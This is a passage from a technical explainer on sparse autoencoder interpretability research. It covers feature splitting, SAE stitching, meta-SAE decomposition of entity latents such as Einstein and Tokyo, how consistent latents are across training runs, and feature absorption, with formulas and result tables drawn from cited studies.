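It can be hard to tell which of the two effects produced a particular entity latent. The largest dictionary has latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both close in direction to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Suppose "Alcatraz" activates only a general San Francisco latent in a smaller dictionary. Under the completeness test, the Alcatraz latent is then new, because Alcatraz had no latent of its own before. But it is also one of the finer latents that replace the San Francisco latent. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know whether the smaller dictionary had already captured the information in the new latent.

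### Stitching latents into a smaller dictionary

SAE stitching measures this directly. Researchers take one latent from the larger dictionary, add it to the smaller one, and see whether the reconstruction improves. Let $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the smaller SAE's error at a token. If the added latent has activation $f$ and a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1, the squared error becomes

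$$\lVert \mathbf{e} - f\mathbf{d} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert^2 - 2f\,(\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d}) + f^2$$

The error falls if $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d} > f/2$, that is, when more than half of what the latent adds was missing from the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction already included most of it, the new latent adds it a second time and the error rises. A fall in the average error over many tokens suggests that the latent carries new information, while a rise suggests that it overlaps with existing latents.

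Bussmann and Leask describe the method in a forum post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, and develop it with others in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also compared two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the latents are sorted by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent in the larger dictionary is "novel" if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one is below a threshold, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. The thresholds, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, were chosen after looking at which latents lowered the error.

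When they added each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one separately, the results were:

| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

About 43% of the larger dictionary's latents were novel by this definition, and nearly all of them improved the reconstruction. Adding all 657 at once cut the error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3.

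The threshold is less reliable for reconstruction latents. About a third of them also lowered the error, so a latent with a similar direction to another is not necessarily redundant. Some latents would also count as novel even if the dictionary didn't grow, since 6% had no close match when the researchers compared dictionaries of the same size.

Reconstruction latents can't simply be added to the smaller dictionary, so the researchers used them to replace the latents they resemble. Most swaps slightly raised the error, but swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. The researchers added the novel latents first and then swapped in the others, which let them move in small steps from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. The same procedure worked for the two Gemma dictionaries, where latents with a similarity below 0.4 tended to lower the error and the others tended to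 raise it.

Part of the improvement from novel latents comes from having more latents active at once. Bussmann and Leask built a combined dictionary of about 40,000 latents, mostly by collecting novel latents from dictionaries of several sizes. It reconstructed activations better than the original dictionary of 98,304. But the combined dictionaries had a much higher L0, the average number of latents active per token. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Training an SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also raise L0 and reduce reconstruction error.

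These dictionaries are also small for a study of entities. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to GPT-2, a dictionary of 1,536 latents would mostly cover things that appear at least once in 1,500 tokens. Few people or places are that common. Even 98,304 latents would cover only names that appear about once in 100,000 tokens, although the 49,152-latent dictionary has a latent for Albert Einstein. The stitching results show that both effects of a larger dictionary are real, but they come mostly from common words and phrases.

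### Three explanations of splitting

Stitching shows that many finer latents overlap with coarser ones, but not why they form. There are three main explanations, and each predicts something different for places and people:

| Explanation | San Francisco | Albert Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| The model has finer features | Latents for things the model treats separately, such as individual districts. Splitting stops once each has a latent. | Latents for distinct uses of the name, such as the physicist and the byword for genius. |
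| Splitting is a by-product of the sparsity penalty | Latents for common combinations, such as the city with restaurants or the city with technology companies. Splitting can continue well beyond the distinctions the model makes. | Latents for Einstein in common contexts, such as physics lessons and lists of quotations. |
| The latents cover one continuous region | Overlapping latents for neighbouring parts of the city, as on a map. | Latents shared with people who are close on some scale, such as year of birth. |

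The explanations can all be true of different latents. Most of the experiments that bear on them use other material than names.

### Finer features in the model

Bricken and colleagues proposed that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature in a cluster its own, so it covers the cluster with a single, more general latent. On this view, a San Francisco latent in a small dictionary summarizes many features for places in the city, and a larger dictionary approximates the model's features more closely.

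Finer latents differ in what they make the model predict. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger one, a latent for "the" in texts about machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", while another for algebra and topology does so for "quotient" and "subgroup". The latent for base64 digits reflects how the text is tokenized. A digit that forms a token by itself can't be followed by another digit, because the two would have become a single token.

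These differences would also appear if the model had one feature for mathematical "the" and another for machine learning, and the dictionary had merged them. The finer latent would then favour "dataset" because the machine learning feature does. Stronger evidence would be an effect on the output that differs from the combined effect of the general latents.

### A by-product of the sparsity penalty

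An SAE can lower its loss by splitting latents even when the model has no finer features. Suppose the model represents a San Francisco restaurant by adding two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for the city and one for restaurants. A dictionary with a latent for each needs two activations of 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with a single latent for San Francisco restaurants can produce the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$:

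$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{city}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{restaurant}} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{both}}$$

The penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$ and the reconstruction doesn't change. A TopK SAE doesn't have this penalty, but its training also favors merging, because the merged latent uses one of the $K$ places instead of two.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* illustrates the result with three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a larger dictionary can learn nine, one for each combination, so that each coloured shape needs only one active latent. The paper also reports latents in larger GPT-2 dictionaries that closely resemble several latents in a smaller one, as would be expected if those latents had merged. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had also seen latents both split and merge from one dictionary to the next.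 Merging doesn't fit a simple hierarchy of finer features, in which each narrow latent would have only one parent.

A latent that merges two features takes the place of one that could represent a new entity. In the simplified units that Michaud and colleagues use, a feature of length 1 adds 1 to the loss each time it appears if it has no latent, and $\lambda$ if it has one. A new entity latent therefore reduces the loss by $1 - \lambda$ per mention, and the restaurant latent reduces it by about $0.59\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, these reductions are 0.9 and 0.059, so a combination would have to be more than about 15 times as common as a new entity to be the better use of a latent. This could explain how a dictionary can have eleven latents for San Francisco while 40% of London's boroughs have none.

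In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Dorrell argues more generally that when the loss is at a minimum, one latent can't be active only when another is, unless their directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have both a San Francisco latent that fires on every mention of the city and an Alcatraz latent that fires on a subset of those mentions. Either finer latents replace the general one, or the general one stops firing on Alcatraz, which is absorption. The model may well represent both "San Francisco" and "Alcatraz", but the training objective prevents the dictionary from showing them together.

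Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations on the kind of text used to train it. This suggests that real SAEs come close to the theory's optimum. The result doesn't show that splitting is always a by-product, because latents for places that the model treats separately would also pass the check. The theory describes an ideal dictionary with a standard sparsity penalty, so it may not fully apply to newer designs.

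The theory also implies that splitting has no natural end. With an unlimited dictionary, an SAE could reach the lowest possible loss with a separate latent for every activation vector in its training data, including one for each mention of San Francisco. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an artificial case in which 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieve a lower combined loss than the best two-latent dictionary. A lower loss is therefore not evidence that a larger dictionary has found more of the model's features.

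The strength of the sparsity penalty affects where splitting stops. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on a small network trained on three simple logical tasks, which limit how many meaningful features it can have. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the size of the network's 64-neuron hidden layer. With a penalty of 0.01, the number of features the SAE found kept growing as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of at least 0.1, it levelled off, though at 10 the SAE found almost nothing.

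Dorrell's analysis offers a reason why a weak penalty leads to more splitting, even though the penalty rewards splitting. At an optimum, another latent can lower the loss only if the error on some activation vector is larger than $\lambda$. A weaker penalty lowers this threshold, so latents for smaller details can reduce the loss.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compares transcoders with a method that divides a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts. The method requires that the parts not needed on a given input can be switched on or off in any combination without disturbing the output. Near-duplicate parts would break this rule, because switching on several together would add the same thing more than once.

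In a four-layer language model, the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, between about 4,000 and 32,000. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the method they compared with transcoders used 6,500 to 7,000 parts whether they allowed it half or four times the standard number. They conclude that the extra transcoder latents are splits rather than new features, and report that comparing the latents' directions confirms this.

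The result is good evidence that the number of live latents can grow even when there is nothing more in the model to find. It is weaker evidence about entities, because the model has only 67 million parameters and probably stores detailed information about few people and places. The two methods also count different things, since one part of the weights could help process thousands of names that each have a distinct activation vector.

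### Several latents for one continuous region

Both previous explanations assume that features are separate directions. Some properties may instead vary continuously, so that their activation vectors form a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. No single latent can follow a curve, but many latents can each cover a short stretch of it. A larger dictionary would then divide the curve into more, shorter stretches.

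Michaud and colleagues showed that SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided points on a circle into ever smaller arcs, and each increase slightly lowered the loss. If a frequent property in a language model behaved this way, it could use up latents that would otherwise go to rare entities. In one simulation with a single such property, an SAE with 100 million latents found only three million features.

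How bad the problem gets depends on two rates. Suppose the loss on a continuous region falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents, and the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to dictionary size $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

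and an ever larger share of the latents goes to regions that the dictionary already covers.

The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet isn't enough to tell which case applies. In this theoretical model, the frequency a concept needs is proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the first case and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the second. The first would be close to the observed $1/N$ if $\alpha$ were small, and the second if $\beta$ were small.

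Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, but two of their results suggest that the problem may be mild. When the artificial points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their direction, as real activations probably do, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. And if many latents shared one small region, their directions should be nearly identical, but few latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries had a near-duplicate. In one dictionary of about 262,000 latents, when a latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour was above 0.97, that neighbour never fired.

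Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found clearer signs of continuous regions in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE and examined properties such as years, days of the week, colours and temperature. Different latents covered different but overlapping ranges of days. Most SAEs had some latents that respond to the last digit of a year, and so fire on every tenth year, and others that respond to the decade. A year is thus partly a combination of two broader properties, although years also lie along a smooth curve.

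Latents that cover the same region did not always point in similar directions. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to group latents by property, comparing directions failed, while measures based on which latents fire together worked well. This is a problem for stitching, which uses cosine similarity to decide which latents are novel. A latent that covers a new stretch of a familiar curve could count as novel just because it points in a different direction.

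The same approach could test the continuous explanation for San Francisco. A reader's comment on Bussmann and Leask's post suggests checking whether latents that split from the same parent fire together. If neighbouring districts often activated overlapping mixtures of the eleven latents, a continuous region would be the likely cause. If the latents rarely fired together, the other two explanations would remain, since finer features in the model and merged latents can both produce that pattern.

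## Whether an entity latent is one unit or a bundle of attributes

If a large dictionary can merge "San Francisco" and "restaurant" into one latent, its latent for Albert Einstein might also merge "scientist", "German" and "famous". Researchers call this composition. Alternatively, the latent might represent a single thing in the model, a person who has those properties. The difference matters because steering with a composite latent would change several attributes at once.

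### The argument for composition

The argument has three steps:

1. Sparsity rewards an SAE for using one latent for properties that occur together.
2. A famous name always brings the same properties with it.
3. The latent for that name should therefore add all of those properties to the reconstruction, which would make its decoder direction a sum of attribute directions.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* supports the first step with its example of coloured shapes, where merging colour and shape halves the number of active latents. The benefit grows with the number of properties. Under a standard sparsity penalty, $k$ properties with perpendicular directions of length 1 incur a penalty of $k\lambda$ as separate latents, but only $\sqrt{k}\,\lambda$ as one latent. For five properties, the penalty falls from $5\lambda$ to about $2.2\lambda$. Merging Einstein's properties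 takes only one extra latent, because his birthplace and profession never change and so occur in only one combination.

In the forum post *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce, Leask and colleagues (2024) argue for the second step. They reason that a model processing Einstein's name probably also represents physicists and Germanness, because those attributes always apply to him. That is plausible, but a dictionary need not put everything about a person into one latent. In Templeton and colleagues' prompt about Kobe Bryant, separate latents for California and the Lakers were active alongside the one for Bryant.

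The third step is a prediction about the decoder directions, so researchers can test it without running the language model.

### Meta-SAEs and the Einstein latent

A meta-SAE is an SAE that learns from the decoder directions of another SAE instead of from a language model's activations. It approximates each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{c} + \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

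where $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed offset, $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is that meta-latent's activation on latent $i$. Only a few of the activations are above zero.

The post and the later paper both use the 49,152-latent dictionary for GPT-2 small. Their meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active on each latent. It had only one direction per latent to learn from, so training went through the whole set hundreds of times. The paper's meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

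The Einstein latent activated six meta-latents. The table also shows how similar its direction is to latents for the same properties in a smaller dictionary, with 3,072 latents:

| Property | Activation of the meta-latent | Similarity to a latent in the smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Astronomy and space | 0.25 | 0.30 |
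| German names, places and words | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | No direct counterpart among the six closest |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | No counterpart among the six closest |

Most of these are attributes of Einstein, but the last is a property of his name. Other latents also mix meaning with spelling. The rugby latent breaks into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, activities and words starting with "R".

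To check the decompositions more widely, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to choose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong options described random latents. "Science, Germany, famous people" is enough to distinguish an Einstein latent from one for the phrase "make sure", but might not distinguish it from one for another German physicist. The meta-latents' descriptions were also based on the latents on which they were active, so they may have hinted at the answer.

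### How closely the parts match a smaller dictionary

Many meta-latents closely matched a latent (similarity above 0.7) in the dictionary of 3,072 latents, but not in the dictionary of 49,152 they came from. The researchers also replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from ordinary SAEs of 768 to 6,144 latents. After they retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the large dictionary's directions only slightly less well. Latents in the large dictionary therefore look like combinations of directions that smaller dictionaries also find.

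The two kinds of dictionary still group latents differently. Bussmann and colleagues linked pairs of latents in the large dictionary that shared a meta-latent, then made the same number of links between pairs that resembled the same latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary. Only about 29% of the links coincided.

They also applied the method to a split latent. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, one latent for the word "talk" activated a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger dictionary, several narrower latents shared that meta-latent, and most added others, such as one for verbs used as nouns. Composition predicts this pattern, but this meta-SAE was trained on eight dictionaries at once, and the researchers suspect that "talk" got its own meta-latent mainly because similar directions recurred across them.

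### Whether the model uses the same parts

A direction can have a short description that the model does not use. One reader of the post objected that a small, imperfect meta-SAE might work even on an ideal dictionary, as long as it could ignore rare properties with little penalty. The reader added that one could equally describe the latents of a large dictionary as "merely" compositions of those in a smaller one, and asked for a mathematical statement of the properties the authors wanted latents to have.

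One of the authors replied that a meta-SAE would find nothing in an ideal dictionary, because its features would have no structure relating them, but that such a dictionary might be neither possible nor desirable. The author agreed that smaller dictionaries would also work, and saw the contribution as showing that latents can be decomposed, rather than that meta-SAEs are the best way to do it. The reply gave no mathematical definition.

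The 55% figure suggests that the directions share structure. If they were random, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain only about 5% of a direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Training the meta-latents would raise that share, but probably not close to 55%.

Shared structure could also arise if a model represents each scientist as a unit and places similar people close together. The average of their directions would then make a useful "scientist" meta-latent, even if the model doesn't use it to construct its representation of Einstein. A meta-SAE can't distinguish these cases because its only input is the latents' directions.

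Another reader noted that a meta-SAE gives every latent equal weight, regardless of how often it fires, so it should represent rare concepts in more detail, and common ones in less, than an ordinary SAE of the same size. An author found this plausible and added that training also pushes a meta-SAE more strongly toward features that tend to split. Both effects could matter for people and places, whose latents fire rarely but may make up a large part of a big dictionary.

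Some of the shared structure comes from how the SAE was trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the directions of a standard BatchTopK dictionary, compared with 42% for a Matryoshka dictionary of the same size. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a high figure as a sign that standard dictionaries contain many redundant and composite latents. The 42% still explained in the Matryoshka dictionary could reflect the model's own structure, or composite latents that the Matryoshka design fails to prevent.

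A meta-SAE is under the same sparsity pressure as any other SAE, so it may also learn combinations of its own. Bussmann and colleagues accept this and don't claim that their meta-latents are the model's true components. The most frequent meta-latent, active on 2% of latents, had no clear meaning.

### What is left to single out Einstein

Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, and his work concerned energy. Of the six properties in the Einstein latent, only astronomy and the capital E would clearly separate the two men. If the latent picks out Einstein reliably, the part of its direction that these six properties don't explain probably matters.

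A rough calculation suggests that the six meta-latents leave much of the Einstein latent's direction unexplained. If the direction has length 1 and the meta-latents are perpendicular, they account for the sum of their squared activations, or about 37% of its squared length. Related properties such as science and astronomy probably overlap, which would raise the figure, but a large remainder is still likely. Bussmann and colleagues write that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents" and leave open whether the remainder is unique to him or would decompose further.

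A longer list of attributes could also identify Einstein, since few other people are associated with both relativity and a Nobel Prize. A remainder therefore does not by itself show that the model has a separate unit for him. Researchers could test for one by steering with only the remainder and checking whether the model begins to mention relativity, Princeton and other things specific to him. The single neurons that gave access to one entity in Qwen2.5-7B make such a unit plausible, but that is a different model.

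### Editing Tokyo with parts of Paris

The post's closest test of whether the parts affect the model is a small version of RAVEL, the benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity at a time. Tokyo and Paris each have their own latent in the 49,152 dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues first replaced the Tokyo latent with the Paris one. They then tried a more selective edit, removing three of Tokyo's meta-latents (for cities, names starting with "T" and Japan) and adding one of Paris's, for features of Romance languages. The table shows which answer GPT-2 small preferred about Tokyo:

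| Attribute | No change | Whole latent replaced | Selected parts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | France | Japan |
| Language | Japanese | French | French |
| Continent | Asia | Europe | Asia |
| Currency | Yen | Euro | Euro |

Editing the whole latent changed all four attributes, as the composition argument predicts. The selective edit changed two of them, so parts of a latent can have different effects on the output.

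The evidence is still thin. The researchers tried every combination of the two cities' meta-latents and reported the ones that worked, and none of them separated some sets of attributes. The selective edit also only just preserved the country. The model originally gave "Japan" about 330 times the probability of "France", but only 2.7 times after the edit.

The labels don't always explain the results either. When the meta-latent for Japan was removed, the model still placed Tokyo in Japan, and adding one for words with "us" in them could make it place Tokyo in France. The researchers found their explanation for the second result unsatisfactory.

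### Whether a composite latent is a bad latent

A latent can be useful even if it decomposes. Bussmann and colleagues compare latents to cells and organisms, both useful levels of description, and suggest that Einstein may sometimes be a better unit than something broader, such as "man". Levinson (2026) tries to make latents harder to decompose in *MetaSAEs*, but still says that Einstein "may still be a good use of a dictionary element".

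Whether to use one entity latent or several attribute latents depends on the task. Detecting mentions of Einstein in a text requires one latent that fires only on him, while changing a city's language but not its country requires a separate latent for each attribute.

Levinson's method trains the SAE and a meta-SAE together. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of latent $i$'s direction, the SAE's loss includes the average over all latents of

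$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The penalty is close to 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs easily and close to 0 for one that it can't. Training alternates between ten steps for the SAE and five for the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE keeps looking for new shared structure.

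Levinson tested it on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. The best of nine settings gave these results:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the firing of two latents | Baseline | 7.5% lower |
| Interpretability score, from −1 to 1 | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Squared reconstruction error | Baseline | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in the language model's prediction loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

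The gain in interpretability is statistically clear but small. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty made reconstruction much worse and raised the correlation. On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised interpretability by 8.6%, but the SAEs had not finished training and the correlation results were mixed.

Levinson's examples also differ from the Einstein case. In Gemma, the ordinary SAE had one latent for both the baking and web-browser senses of "cookies", and the penalty produced a separate latent for each. A text about cookies usually involves only one of these senses, whereas Einstein is a scientist and German at the same time. Separating word senses produces more specific latents, while splitting an Einstein latent into attributes would produce more general ones. None of the examples is a person or place, so the penalty's effect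 on an entity latent remains unclear.

### Whether separate training runs find the same latents

If an entity latent is a real unit of the model, an SAE with a different random starting point should usually find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. They paired the latents of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

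Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared between runs. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no match in any other. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. Both authors' research group, EleutherAI, had reported 53% for Pythia in an earlier post, so the exact figure is uncertain. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries in both reports, and higher for SAEs with plain ReLU.

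Many, but not all, unshared latents were hard to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single run can therefore miss latents that people would consider meaningful.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement across 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The two studies differ in model, location and dictionary size, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, a looser test.

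The unstable latents mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Although the individual latents changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space, which different runs seem to divide in different ways. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8%.

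These averages may be too optimistic for people and places. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in separate runs on Pythia 160M, but rarer latents matched less well:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
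| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A latent for a place that appears once in a million tokens would fall in the first row. Even the unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' study fired about 1,800 times per million tokens on average. None of these studies reports results for entity latents separately.

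Poor agreement between runs on an entity can also have more than one cause. If a borough appears just often enough to have a 50% chance of its own latent, some runs could have one and others not, because the dictionary has limited room. That would be little evidence of whether the latent is composite when it does appear. If both runs have a latent for the borough but its direction differs, that is better evidence that the latent's contents are partly arbitrary.

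Good agreement between training runs wouldn't show that a latent is indivisible, either, because every run may produce the same composite latent if the training text always rewards merging those properties.

### Evidence for stable units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that models have basic features. They assume that each activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set, and that the features occur in every combination and at varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least $2K$.

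This result doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, because a shape has only one colour and the strengths don't vary. It applies only partly to Einstein's name. Other people can be German or scientists, so a dictionary can separate those two properties, but the data give no basis for separating two properties that occur only with Einstein and always together.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also prove a version for imperfect dictionaries, where small dictionaries recover the most common features and larger ones add rarer features. They tested it on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

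They explain the rest as what they call molecules, which are directions in small dictionaries that merge several basic features and split into separate latents in larger dictionaries. For example, one latent responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while a larger dictionary had a separate latent for each. Meta-SAEs work in the opposite direction, breaking latents of a large dictionary into parts that resemble those of a small one. Since decomposition works in both directions, it alone can't show which latents are more basic.

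Their largest dictionary for Google's Gemini embedding model has latents for music, jazz and John Coltrane. A dictionary can therefore have separate latents for a musician and his field. The Coltrane latent's direction might still include some of the jazz direction, because the theory determines when such latents fire but not the exact direction of the more specific one.

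## How category latents are absorbed into entity latents

A dictionary can have one latent for cities and another for Paris, yet only the Paris latent may fire on the name "Paris". This is called absorption. The Paris latent carries the city direction there, so the city latent does not fire. The city latent otherwise looks normal. It fires on Lyon, Osaka and Denver, and its strongest examples are all cities, so a person reading them would label it "cities" without noticing that it misses Paris.

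Absorption involves a parent feature and a child feature whose presence always implies the parent's. Paris implies city, for example, but not the reverse. Every category has children, because each member implies the category. Many attributes have them too. For example, Paris also implies France.

Splitting and composition result from the same pressure to keep few latents active, but they leave the dictionary in a different state:

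| Effect | The general latent for cities | What fires on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Gone, with narrower latents in its place | A narrower category latent, such as one for European capitals |
| Composition | May or may not exist | One latent that merges properties the dictionary could represent separately |
| Absorption | Still present, and fires on most cities | The Paris latent, whose direction includes the city direction |

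An absorbing latent is also a composite, since it merges a category with the identity of one member. But a composite latent doesn't always leave a gap in another latent's firing, because the dictionary may have no separate latent for the properties the composite merges.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption*. They regard splitting as fairly harmless when the narrower latents are easy to find. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L", and anyone who wants to detect the letter in either case can use both. The gaps that absorption leaves are harder to find because they look arbitrary.

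### Why one latent costs less than two

Suppose the model represents Paris as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. One, $\mathbf{c}$, stands for "city", and the other, $\mathbf{e}$, stands for whatever distinguishes Paris from other cities:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{e}$$

The result depends on which latents the dictionary has. With a standard sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$, the costs at the name are approximately:

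| Latents available | Active on "Paris" | Sparsity penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| City only | City, at 1 | $\lambda$ | 1 |
| City, and the identity of Paris | Both, at 1 | $2\lambda$ | 0 |
| City, and a merged latent for Paris | The merged latent, at $\sqrt{2}$ | $1.41\lambda$ | 0 |

The merged latent has the direction $(\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$, so it rebuilds the whole vector alone. One latent fires instead of two, as with the latent that merges San Francisco with restaurants. If the city latent also fired, it would add the city direction a second time, so the SAE does best when the city latent does not fire on Paris.

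The San Francisco restaurant latent takes up an extra place in the dictionary, though, because restaurants exist in other cities and the dictionary still needs one latent for restaurants and another for San Francisco. Absorbing "city" into the Paris latent takes up no extra place, because Paris is always a city and the merged latent can replace the one for Paris's identity.

Absorption can happen only when the dictionary has a latent for the specific entity. If it has none for a small village, the city latent has to fire there, because no other latent can supply the city direction. Absorption is therefore most likely for entities that appear often enough in text to get their own latent. A city latent could work well on obscure towns and fail to fire on London and Paris. As a dictionary grows, more entities get their own latents, so category latents can fail to fire on more of them.

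A latent stays silent on one member of its category if its encoder learns to exclude that member. With the encoder direction $\mathbf{c} - \mathbf{e}$, the match with Paris is

$$(\mathbf{c} - \mathbf{e}) \cdot (\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{e}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

while the match with a city whose identity is perpendicular to $\mathbf{e}$ is still 1. The decoder direction remains $\mathbf{c}$. Looking only at the decoder, a researcher would see a perfect city latent.

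The same argument applies to attributes. If the Paris latent absorbs "France", the France latent does not fire on "Paris", so there is no active France latent for an interchange test such as RAVEL to switch off.

### The proof and a model with four features

Chanin and colleagues prove a gradual version of this argument. They let a number $\delta$ run from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for full absorption. In terms of the Paris example, the two latents are:

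| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| City | $\mathbf{c} - \delta\mathbf{e}$ | $\mathbf{c}$ |
| Paris | $\mathbf{e}$ | $\mathbf{e} + \delta\mathbf{c}$ |

On Paris, the city latent has an activation of $1 - \delta$ and the Paris latent an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{c} + (\mathbf{e} + \delta\,\mathbf{c}) = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{e}$$

so it is exact for every value of $\delta$. It is also exact when the input is just $\mathbf{c}$, a city with no identity of its own. If Paris makes up a share $p_{\text{Paris}}$ of inputs and such cities a share $p_{\text{other}}$, the average total activation is

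$$p_{\text{Paris}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other}}$$

Increasing $\delta$ lowers this total without making the reconstruction worse, so training favours $\delta = 1$, where the city latent does not fire on Paris.

This version of the proof leaves out the length of the decoder directions, so the penalty at Paris falls from 2 to 1. The penalty used for Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs includes that length. Its value at Paris is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds for both kinds of penalty.

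The proof shows that the loss falls along one particular path, but not that training follows it. Chanin and colleagues tested this by training an SAE on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. The SAE had exactly four latents, enough to represent each feature with its own latent.

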